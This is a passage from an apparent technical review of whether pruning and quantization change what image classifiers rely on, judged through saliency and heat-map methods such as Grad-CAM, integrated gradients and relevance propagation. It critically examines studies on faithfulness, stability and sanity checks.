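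The saliency maps changed as well, by an average absolute deviation of about 7.5%. Schwaiger and colleagues call this significant, and one of them, Schwienbacher, had already concluded from such maps in a 2021 thesis, *The Effects of Model Compression on the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, that compressed networks are functionally different from their originals. The number is hard to interpret without a baseline. An average difference of 7.5% could come from two maps that mark separate areas, each covering 3.75% of the image, at full strength and leave the rest blank, or from two maps that mark the same broad area at slightly different strengths.

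Schwaiger and colleagues found that compression did not systematically shift the networks' attention, introduce systematic errors or favour particular classes. Park and colleagues' view predicts a drift away from the object, but these results look more like changes in no consistent direction. They don't refute that view, because the study did not measure how much of each map fell on the object, and Schwaiger and colleagues themselves question how much their saliency maps reveal. Inconsistent changes would still matter for safety, because an engineer who has worked out how a traffic-sign classifier tends to fail could not assume that the compressed version fails on the same signs.

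## The case that pruning concentrates a network on the features that matter

A trained image network usually has far more weights than it needs, and researchers can often remove most of them with little loss of accuracy. If the surplus weights add only noise, a network without some of them should rely on fewer features, and mainly on the most useful ones. Its heat maps should be sharper than the original network's. People who hold this view generally claim this only for light pruning and expect heavy pruning to do harm.

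### Surplus weights as noise

The gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the active routes from that pixel to the output, where each route contributes the product of its weights. A few strong routes carry the features the network has learned, while a very large number of weak routes add small positive and negative amounts that vary from pixel to pixel and look like speckle in a heat map. Pruning the smallest weights removes weak routes and keeps the strong ones. If the network then trains further, it has less capacity for minor cues and must rely on the features that predict the label best.

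Park and colleagues also assume that a compressed network has less capacity, but they expect it to keep the shortcuts. The two sides disagree about which cues are strongest. Magnitude pruning removes weak cues, whether or not they are legitimate. If the object predicts the label better than the background does, pruning should favour the object. But the copyright tag in the horse photographs was a strong cue, so the argument gives no reason to expect that pruning would remove it.

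If a network's weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 20% account for only about 0.4% of the sum of the squared weights, so deleting them should hardly reduce the speckle. A large improvement after such light pruning would more likely come from the training that follows.

### Heat maps after light pruning

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, reset the rest to their initial values, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle to prune further. The original network's accuracy was 84.2%, and networks with 10% to 70% of their weights removed had accuracies between 83.1% and 85.6%.

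They measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. If $r_1$ to $r_d$ are the absolute values of the $d$ pixels, sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{r_k}{\sum_i r_i}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

The index is 0 if all pixels have the same value and close to 1 if one pixel accounts for the entire total. It rose with pruning, peaking at about 10% for plain gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients, and then levelled off.

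To measure faithfulness, they removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, filled the gaps with values based on neighbouring pixels and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. With plain gradients, accuracy fell faster in the pruned networks, and the best score came at 20% pruning. With integrated gradients, pruning up to 20% made almost no difference. Gains appeared only beyond 30% and were largest at 50% to 70%.

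Light pruning improved the heat maps from plain gradients, as this view predicts, but not those from integrated gradients on the same networks. If pruning had made the networks rely on fewer features, I would expect both methods to improve. Pruning may instead have reduced the noise in the plain gradients, which would make the maps easier to read without changing what the network relied on. Each pruned network was also retrained, which can change heat maps considerably by itself, and Suwal and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between training runs.

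A more concentrated map is not evidence of a better strategy either. Pruning the toy horse detector raised the Gini index of its three relevances from 0.14 to 0.35 but also made its decision depend on the copyright tag.

Suwal and colleagues also looked for larger visual patterns with CRAFT. This method cuts images of one class into patches, finds ten recurring patterns in the network's activations and estimates how much the output depends on each. For parachutes, the most important pattern in the unpruned network was a brightly coloured canopy against a blue sky, with an importance of 0.495. After 10% pruning it was a small parachute in a clear sky (0.449), and after 20% it was a close-up of a canopy (0.374). From 30% onwards, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with water scenes and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy was still 84.0%.

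This evidence covers only one class and was judged by eye. Light pruning kept the patterns coherent, but the top pattern became less important, which is not what we would expect if pruning concentrated the network on the features that matter. At 20% pruning, another pattern, with an importance of 0.180, was mostly blue sky, the same cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues' network used for aeroplanes.

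In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability" in networks that recognise traffic signs. They trained VGG-16 on American and German signs, and ResNet-18 on American signs only. They removed 10% to 20% of the weights or channels, either before or after training.

Their own Gini scores do not show more concentrated maps. The index differed from the original network's by at most 0.01 in the VGG-16 networks they pruned after training, and was lower by 0.04 to 0.25 in those they pruned before training on American signs. They argue that the index misses an improvement visible in the maps, such as a clearer outline of a pedestrian after pruning. That may be so, but the claim then rests on a few pictures.

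In the removal test, nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks lost accuracy faster than the original on American signs, but on German signs the curves overlapped. The pruned networks for American signs started out less accurate than the original, at 91.3% to 95.4% against 97.6%, while most of those for German signs were at least as accurate as the original. So for VGG-16, the steeper curves appeared where pruning had already reduced accuracy. ResNet-18 doesn't fit this pattern, because one pruned version was more accurate than the original, at 99.4% against 98.3%, and still had a steeper curve.

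The original ResNet-18's curve was almost flat. *Smaller is Better* treats this as proof that its heat maps were unfaithful. But the network may have recognised signs from whichever pixels were left, in which case no map could have produced a steep curve.

The paper also argues mathematically, but without proof, that pruning should help because it makes the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$ smaller and so more stable. This is false in general. For example, if an output equals $1.0x - 0.9x$, with the two terms computed by separate routes, deleting the smaller weight raises the slope from 0.1 to 1. A smaller gradient also wouldn't necessarily give a clearer map, since halving every value leaves the same pixels standing out.

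### The search for a sweet spot

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin. They trained each on ImageNet, then repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the weights and retrained, until almost none were left. They used the object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012 to measure what share of the relevance and what share of the highest-ranked pixels fell inside the outline.

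They looked for "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which both accuracy and these scores improve. ResNet-18 had one at 15% and ResNet-50 at 25.8%. Swin had a partial one at 50%, where one of its scores got worse, and ViT-B/32 had none. They conclude that pruning generally degrades interpretability, with exceptions that depend on the architecture.

The exceptions could be partly luck. Removing 98.5% of the weights takes about nineteen rounds of 20% pruning, and each round gives several scores, so some pruning level may well beat the original by chance. A peak at 15% would be more convincing if it also appeared in networks trained from other random seeds.

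The localisation scores of the two ResNets also stayed level or rose as accuracy fell at high sparsity, so a high score does not mean the network is working well. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon before pruning, then as a chameleon and finally as a Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly emphasised the texture of the scales, but because the scales are part of the fish, the localisation scores would not reflect this shift.

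Cassano and colleagues also tested networks without heat maps, by measuring accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images. One set was silhouettes, which preserve an object's shape but not its texture. If pruning concentrated a network on shape, accuracy on silhouettes should rise. ResNet-18 had sweet spots on silhouettes at pruning rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but this looks more like random variation than a steady shift towards shape. Accuracy on the distorted sets generally fell as pruning increased.

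### What people see in the maps

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) used human participants instead. They fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 on Imagenette and pruned its convolutional layers at compression rates of 2, 4, 8 and 32, where a rate of 2 leaves half the weights and a rate of 32 leaves about 3%. They retrained each pruned network and made Grad-CAM maps for 500 test images. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then completed 37,500 tasks across three experiments.

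In the first experiment, which collected 10,000 answers, workers saw one map from the unpruned network and one from a pruned network, and chose the more reasonable one. Among those who had a preference, 53.4% chose the pruned network's map at rate 2, but only 47.1% did at rate 32.

The second experiment compared pruning rates 1 (no pruning), 2, 4 and 8, using 15,000 answers on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Workers rated all three pruned networks above the original, by 0.013 at rate 2, 0.010 at rate 4 and 0.027 at rate 8. With 2,500 answers per comparison and a typical spread of about one point, the standard error is about 0.02, so none of these tiny differences is clearly different from zero. Agreement among the workers was also low, at 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

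In the third experiment, the workers' task had a correct answer. They saw only the 10% of pixels that a map ranked highest and had to name the object or say they didn't know.

| Compression rate | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no pruning) | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 2 | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
| 4 | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
| 8 | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 32 | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

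The 0.56-point gain at rate 2 is smaller than its standard error, which is about one percentage point even if all 2,500 answers per rate were independent. They weren't, because five people saw each picture. The drop of about four points is more likely to be real, since it appears at all three higher rates. So the experiment is better evidence that heavy pruning hurts than that light pruning helps.

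Results also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For dogs, the share of correct answers rose from 90.0% without pruning to 97.2% at rate 8. For parachutes, it fell from 88.0% to 80.4% at rate 2 and 71.2% at rate 4, which fits the loss of coherent parachute patterns that Suwal and colleagues saw in a different network. One photograph of a chainsaw illustrates the case for light pruning. The unpruned network's map marked mainly a person's pose and a tree, and one of five workers named the object. At rates 2 and 4, the map marked the chainsaw itself, and four workers named it at rate 2 and all five at rate 4. At rates 8 and 32, the map again marked the surroundings, and no workers named the chainsaw.

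Asking people to name the object from the marked pixels in effect tests whether those pixels locate the object, not whether the network needed them.

### Earlier evidence from concepts and quantized networks

The idea that pruning might make a network easier to interpret is older than these studies. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested it on ResNet-50 with network dissection, which compares the regions where each unit responds most strongly with labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap (intersection over union) with at least one concept exceeds 0.05.

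Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers until accuracy began to fall, when roughly 10% to 17% of the weights were left. This held for networks trained from three different seeds.

The units did change, however. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of these responded to the same concept as before, so only a little over half of the original units kept their concept. The networks were retrained from an early stage after each round of pruning, which may account for much of the change.

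In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning makes a network's decisions depend on fewer of its internal nodes. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched a vision transformer for a "circuit", a small set of nodes that still reproduces the network's decisions about the class when every other node is fixed at its average activation. In the original network, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. After Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights with Wanda and trained the network further, the average rose slightly, to between 15.6% and 15.9%. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but by less.

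Zhang notes that language models trained with most weights fixed at zero do have much smaller circuits, with about one-sixteenth as many connections on simple tasks. This may be because a network can organise its computation around sparsity while it learns, whereas pruning only removes parts of a computation that has already formed. Suwal and colleagues reset the weights and retrained them, which is closer to learning with sparse weights, so Zhang's result doesn't directly refute theirs.

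In *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023) reported that networks quantized to 8 bits gave more compact activation maps than their full-precision originals. They compared four networks on ImageNet using EigenCAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the last convolutional layer regardless of the predicted class. For each network, they studied the 2,500 images whose maps differed most. In four example pictures, the quantized networks' maps gave tighter boxes around the animal.

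Over all the selected images, the overlap between these boxes and the labelled ones rose by only 0.016 to 0.106 percentage points (from 27.84% to 27.94% for ResNet-18), which is too small a gain to support a general claim. On a scale from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square difference between the selected pairs of maps averaged between 144 and 167, more than the roughly 104 expected for two maps of unrelated random values. Some maps may therefore have been inverted, with the object dark in one and bright in the other. EigenCAM can produce such inversions because the calculation that extracts the dominant pattern does not fix its sign.

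Rogers and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, with mixed results. MobileNetV3's deletion score fell from 7.6% to 1.5% (lower is better), but its insertion score also fell, from 44.7% to 32.0% (higher is better). Both scores would fall if the network lost confidence more easily when part of the image was missing, even if its maps were no better or worse than before.

### Steeper curves from fragile networks

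The same objection applies to the removal tests on pruned networks, and removing random pixels controls for it. Suppose that removing a fifth of the pixels, starting with the marked ones, lowers the original network's accuracy from 84% to 70% and the pruned network's from 84% to 55%. The pruned network's map looks twice as good. But if removing a random fifth lowers the original's accuracy to 80% and the pruned network's to 65%, then choosing the marked pixels lowered accuracy by the same extra 10 points in each network. The pruned network's map is therefore no better, and its accuracy fell further only because the network is more fragile.

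This control is simple, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) used a version of it to compare ordinary networks with ones trained to resist adversarial attacks. Neither of the 2025 studies by Suwal's group reports it. Fragility could plausibly explain their steeper curves, because Hooker and others found that pruned networks are more sensitive to corrupted images. It would also explain why integrated gradients scored best at 50% to 70% pruning, the same levels at which background noise returned to the maps.

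Zhang ran the control on 2,000 ImageNet images, using networks with 10% to 90% of their weights removed. The baseline was an unpruned network given the same further training. In the first two columns below, a smaller area means the class probability fell faster during deletion. The last two columns give the advantage of the map's order over a random order, for deletion and for insertion.

| Weights removed | Deletion area, marked pixels first | Deletion area, random order | Deletion advantage | Insertion advantage |
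| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.175 | 0.324 |
| 10% | 0.206 | 0.384 | 0.178 | 0.319 |
| 30% | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.190 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.184 | 0.318 |
| 70% | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.137 | 0.346 |
| 90% | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.261 |

The network with 90% of its weights removed loses confidence almost as fast when pixels disappear at random (second column), so its large lead in the first column may not mean that its maps are the best. It was also less confident to begin with, at 0.59 against 0.89 on intact images. Zhang found the same fragility inside the networks. When a random 10% of the nodes were fixed at their averages, the original kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks pruned by 70% kept about half, and those pruned by 90% kept almost none.

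For light pruning, the table gives little support to either side. Between 10% and 50% pruning, the deletion advantage is slightly larger than the baseline's and the insertion advantage is slightly smaller. At 70%, the deletion advantage falls from 0.175 to 0.137, but as a share of the random curve it barely changes, from 45% to 43%. At 90%, the deletion advantage is poor on both measures.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that, even with random removal, these curves also depend on a network's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). Doubling all of a network's class scores changes its probabilities, and therefore its deletion curve, without changing any prediction. Accuracy curves, such as those in the studies by Suwal's group, avoid this problem.

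Images with missing parts are also unlike anything in the training data. When Hesse and colleagues blanked out the most damaging patch of each image, a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 41.9%. After they fine-tuned the network on images with random blank patches, it dropped from 76.9% to 54.0%. So about a third of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from missing information.

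Their alternative is to fine-tune each network in this way, then blank one patch at a time and record how much the class score drops. The heat map's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the relevance it assigns to each patch. If every drop is twice as large because the pruned network is more fragile, the ranking stays the same, and so does the heat map's score. This makes the method suitable for comparing a pruned network with its original, although the fine-tuning could change what either network relies on.

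Some evidence from language models counts against this view. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy often held up well. For instance, Llama 2 answered 76.3% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly before pruning and 76.0% after losing four layers.

The researchers explained 200 examples from each of eight datasets with LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP. Then they measured how much confidence dropped when they removed the highest-ranked words and when they kept only those words. Faithfulness often got worse, and it could change a great deal while accuracy stayed stable. The two tests need separate interpretation because a network that only became more fragile should lose more confidence on both, which would improve its score on the first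 and worsen it on the second. Removing a whole layer is a much cruder change than deleting the smallest 20% of weights, so the result may not carry over to light pruning of image networks.

### Agreement on heavy compression

Supporters of light pruning and those who think compression pushes networks towards shortcuts both expect heavy pruning to do harm, but their evidence comes largely from different amounts of pruning. Park and colleagues removed at least 60% of the weights in their unstructured pruning experiments and 70% of the channels in their structured one, while the best results for light pruning come from networks that lost between 10% and 50%. Both sides could therefore be right about the range they tested.

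There is also evidence of harm under heavy pruning beyond the parachute patterns and the crowd experiments. Cassano and colleagues cite a study by Ghosh and Batmanghelich in which Grad-CAM maps moved from the object to the background as pruning increased. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* found that magnitude pruning of medical classifiers preserved faithfulness at low and moderate levels, but at higher levels made faithfulness, accuracy and stability collapse together.

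There is no common threshold for "heavy" pruning. The parachute patterns began to deteriorate at 30% pruning, and people's recognition of objects declined somewhere between 50% and 75%. In ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units held steady until about 90% of the weights were gone. The method of pruning matters too. In the medical study, the two methods that choose weights by their gradients kept faithfulness fairly stable at every pruning level. Their heat maps still marked regions that affected the output, even as the networks' predictions got worse.

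## Whether a changed heat map shows a changed strategy

A heat map depends on the explanation method as well as on the network. When compression changes the map, the network may now rely on different evidence, or the method may no longer work properly on the compressed network. 8-bit quantization changed EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps far more than its Grad-CAM maps, so at least one of these methods must sometimes mislead.

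### Pruned networks for X-rays and skin lesions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, in which Khalid, Saleem and colleagues pruned medical image classifiers and then looked for the reason their Grad-CAM maps broke down. They used about 112,000 chest X-rays, labelled for 19 conditions and "no finding", and about 34,000 images of eight kinds of skin lesion. In both collections a few labels are very common and others rare. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, both pretrained on ImageNet, and pruned them in four ways:

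- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, here with one threshold for the whole network.
- SNIP scores each weight $\theta_i$ by $|\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i|$, a first-order estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change without it, and removes the lowest scores.
- GraSP scores each weight by $-\theta_i\,(Hg)_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, and tries to keep the weights that let the pruned network go on learning.
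- Random pruning ignores the weights' values.

They removed up to 95% of the weights in steps of five percentage points and repeated everything with three random seeds, which made 960 configurations. They measured the average precision of each configuration on the full test set. They also measured the stability and faithfulness of the Grad-CAM maps on 500 test images per collection. Stability is the overlap between the top 20% of pixels in a map and in the original network's map, and faithfulness is how far the class probability falls as the marked pixels are removed.

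| Method | Training after pruning | Average precision | Stability | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNIP | Yes | Declines gradually | Declines gradually | Roughly steady |
| GraSP | Yes | Drops early, then declines slowly | Drops early, then levels off | Roughly steady |
| Magnitude | No | Holds, then collapses | Holds, then collapses | Holds, then collapses |
| Random | No | Collapses early | Collapses early | Collapses early |

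Rare conditions generally lost precision sooner than common ones under all four methods. Stability and faithfulness did not follow this pattern, so the network can get worse at detecting a rare disease without that disease's heat maps deteriorating faster than the others.

### Near-zero gradients

To explain the collapse, Khalid and colleagues examined the two quantities used to compute a Grad-CAM map at 95% pruning, the activations of a late layer and the gradients of the class score with respect to those activations. They counted gradients below 0.0001 and activations below 0.01 as near zero. The table gives the results for X-rays, and those for skin lesions were similar.

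| Method | ResNet-50, near-zero gradients | ResNet-50, near-zero activations | DenseNet-121, near-zero gradients | DenseNet-121, near-zero activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 29.2% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 14.9% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 41.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 27.8% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% | 97.9% | 67.2% |

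After magnitude pruning, nearly all the gradients were negligible, but most of the activations were not. Khalid and colleagues conclude that the maps degenerate because the gradients collapse, not because the network's features disappear. If so, the maps could fail while the network still uses the same features.

Small gradients alone can't explain why a heat map changed. Grad-CAM weights each activation map by its average gradient, so making every gradient a thousand times smaller would make every value in the heat map a thousand times smaller. Khalid and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and compare only the highest pixels, so their stability score wouldn't change. The share of near-zero gradients is also a poor guide to map quality. GraSP left 93.3% of DenseNet-121's gradients near zero, but the network's maps stayed about as faithful as before.

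In ResNet-50 the gradients have a simple meaning. The network averages each activation map $F^k$ of its last convolutional block over 7 × 7 positions and passes the averages to a final linear layer, so the class score is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_p F^k_p.$$

The gradient at every position of map $k$ is therefore $w_k/49$. If Khalid and colleagues took the gradients at this block, as is usual, a gradient below 0.0001 means that the final-layer weight is smaller than about 0.005 or was pruned.

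The random pruning results allow a check. If pruning covered the final layer too, it would have deleted about 95% of that layer's weights. Since 29.2% of the remaining weights were already near zero, 96.5% of the layer's weights would then be zero or near zero, which is exactly the reported figure. For skin lesions, the same calculation gives 96.4%, against a reported 96.2%.

On this reading, magnitude pruning removed nearly all of ResNet-50's final layer. A single threshold for the entire network can do that if one layer's weights are mostly small. The class score is then little more than the constant $b$, whatever the image shows. Precision collapses, deleting pixels has no effect on the output, and the heat map is blank or close to it. A blank map is correct for such a network, so Grad-CAM did not fail. The collapse is also not evidence about whether a working network would have changed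 its strategy.

Rescaling can make heat maps misleading because it stretches a map whose highest value is 0.00001 to the same range as one whose highest value is 1. A few leftover connections can then produce a vivid map from almost no evidence. Comparing the maps before rescaling would reveal this.

### Activations that no longer depend on the image

The surviving activations are also weaker evidence than they seem. In ResNet-50, magnitude pruning reduced the share of near-zero activations from 58.4% to 3.4%, so the pruned network had far more active units than the original. Deleting 95% of the weights seems unlikely to give a network more features.

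*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) describes a process that could produce this result. Pruning makes each layer's sums vary less from image to image, but batch normalisation still uses the averages it collected before pruning. Suppose the input to one channel used to have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. If pruning removes the channel's weights, its input is 0 for every image. The normalisation still subtracts −1, so with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the channel stays active with an output of 1 for every image and carries no information.

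The loss of variance compounds with depth. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, the last one has about 7% left. In a ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed, the activations in late layers were so close to constant that the network put more than 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images in the same class. Saikumar and Varghese then recomputed the normalisation averages on a small set of training images without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to 49.2%, compared with 91.6% before pruning. In ResNeXt-101, a larger network with 80% of its weights removed, accuracy rose from at most 4.1% to 78.9%.

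These recoveries suggest that much of what a network has learned can survive pruning even when its output is useless. To help interpret the medical heat maps, a researcher could try a similar repair by exempting the final layer from pruning and recomputing the averages, then draw the maps again. If the new maps matched the original network's, magnitude pruning would have interrupted the signal without giving the network a new strategy. The repair may be incomplete, because the damage is uneven. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) reports that some channels lose almost all their variance under global magnitude pruning while others in the same layer stay active, and that amplifying the damaged channels may only amplify noise.

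The repair would also separate the effect of the pruning method from that of training. Only the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained after pruning, which let their final layers and normalisation averages adapt. Saikumar and Varghese found that elaborate criteria for choosing weights improved a pruned MobileNet's accuracy by at most 2% over plain magnitude, and that most of the gain from such methods came from adjusting the remaining weights afterwards. They tested criteria other than SNIP and GraSP, but their result makes training the likelier explanation for much of those two methods' advantage.

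### Combining stability and faithfulness

Stability and faithfulness are more informative together than separately, because stability shows whether the compressed network's map has changed and faithfulness shows whether that map still describes the compressed network.

| | High faithfulness | Low faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High stability** | The strategy has probably survived, as far as the map can show | The map may be hiding a change |
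| **Low stability** | Evidence of a new strategy | The map has stopped being informative |

Calling stability or faithfulness "high" or "low" requires a reference value. For stability, a natural reference is the similarity between two uncompressed networks trained from different seeds. For faithfulness, it is how much better the original network's heat map scores than deleting pixels in random order. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the replacement value and the order of removal both influence such scores, so the test is worth repeating with a second replacement value.

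Magnitude pruning at 95% gave low values of both measures. The network may have changed its strategy, lost it or kept it in a form that no longer reaches the output, and the heat map can't distinguish these cases. Such maps are not evidence that compression shifts a network's reliance to the background, even if they highlight the background.

GraSP comes closest to combining low stability with high faithfulness. Its maps moved away from the unpruned network's as soon as pruning began, but the regions they marked still affected the output, as would be expected if the network had a new strategy. However, the GraSP and unpruned networks were trained separately, and retraining alone can change heat maps considerably. Khalid and colleagues trained the unpruned networks from three seeds, so the overlap among their maps would show how much change to expect without pruning.

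Two faithful maps can also differ because the image contains more evidence than either network needs. If a chest X-ray shows a diseased area on each side, either one might be enough for the diagnosis, and the two maps might emphasise different sides. The evidence for a new strategy is much stronger if deleting the pixels ranked highest in the original network's map hardly changes the compressed network's output.

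Khalid and colleagues suggest that the steady faithfulness of SNIP and GraSP means the pruned networks still rely on clinically meaningful parts of the image. But a network that relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray could score just as well on faithfulness.

High stability with low faithfulness is the easiest combination to misread, because the maps from before and after compression look alike. The compressed network may have a new strategy that the method doesn't detect, or it may now rely on so much of the image that no small region matters much. In both cases, someone who measured only stability would report that nothing had changed.

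Researchers need to combine the measures image by image, because averages can hide which maps are both changed and faithful. Suppose that half of the maps are stable and faithful, and the other half are changed and unfaithful. Both averages would be middling. They would be the same if half of the maps were stable but unfaithful and the other half were changed but faithful, although the second case has much more evidence of a new strategy.

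### Maps that survive random weights

A heat map can stay stable while the network changes if the method depends little on the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, from the output back to the input. Such a network can no longer classify anything, so its heat maps should change substantially. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of a normally trained network.

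Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs. A compression study that discards the signs could therefore miss a large change.

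Even Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. Its maps were among the least changed when compared by structural similarity, close to those of Guided Backpropagation. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM combines activation maps from the last convolutional layer, which stay the same when only the layers above it are randomized.

For relevance propagation, the result depends on the rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved why the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ tends to ignore the later layers. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector in the same direction. For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance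 starts at the left unit, the left side holds 60% after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts at the right unit, the left side holds 49.6% after three layers, so the two maps are almost identical even though they explain different units.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. For rules that converge in this way, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1. Negative contributions keep the basic rule from converging. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ did not prevent convergence. A composite of rules helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but could not change the detail within them, and on ResNet-50 the maps still converged.

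The problem has also appeared in a newer variant called SplitLRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, and the SplitLRP maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the method had detected the change.

### The reply from the developers of relevance propagation

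Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers read too much into randomisation tests. Several members of the group helped develop relevance propagation. They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest. Relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation identified the regions the network relied on much better than gradient methods did, although they had done worse on the randomisation test.

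One reason is that the test gives noisy maps good scores. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their structural similarity is also close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned random speckle would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks partly resemble such noise, which makes them look more sensitive to the weights than they are.

Randomizing the weights near the output also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations tend to remain influential, too. Binder and colleagues show that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet-34, the skip connections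 carried so much of the signal past one randomized layer that the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map hardly changed, as a faithful map should in that case.

They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but not which of two responsive methods is better. This is a good defence against the claim that every stable map is a failure. But it doesn't address the proof by Sixt and colleagues, which concerns maps that stay the same even when the class being explained changes, so the $\beta = 0$ rule remains a poor choice for detecting changes in the later layers.

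*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a middle position, that such maps show which input information the network uses but not how important each input is. If so, they could still reveal that a network uses a copyright tag as a shortcut, but they would be poorly suited to showing that compression had doubled its reliance on a tag it already used.

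### Networks that differ only by rounding

Rounding weights to 8 bits is a tiny change compared with replacing them with random numbers, so a method that passes the randomisation test may still be too insensitive to detect it. Some methods greatly magnify small changes, so their heat maps can also suggest a changed strategy when the strategy is the same.

In the earlier example, a unit has contributions of 1.0 and −0.9 and a relevance of 1 to pass on. If rounding turns the −0.9 into −0.8, the relevance of the first input falls from 10 to 5 under the basic rule and from 1.82 to 1.67 under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$, it stays at 1. How much the same rounding error changes the relevance therefore depends on the rule.

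Maeß and colleagues provide a way to choose a setting between these extremes. They compute one map for each output of the network, scale each map to a total of 1, and arrange the maps as the columns of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_K$. A large $\sigma_1$ means that the method can magnify noise. If all the others are zero, every output gets the same map. Their score,

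$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}{\sigma_1},$$

ranges from 1, when the maps are all the same, to $\sqrt{K}$, when all the singular values are equal. They argue that a moderate $\gamma$ can keep noise low and still distinguish between outputs. A researcher could choose $\gamma$ in this way on the original network and use it for both.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM and relevance propagation in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network, and that the speckle in plain gradients partly reflects a real reliance on fine detail. If rounding mainly changed how a network uses fine texture, a smooth map could miss the change.

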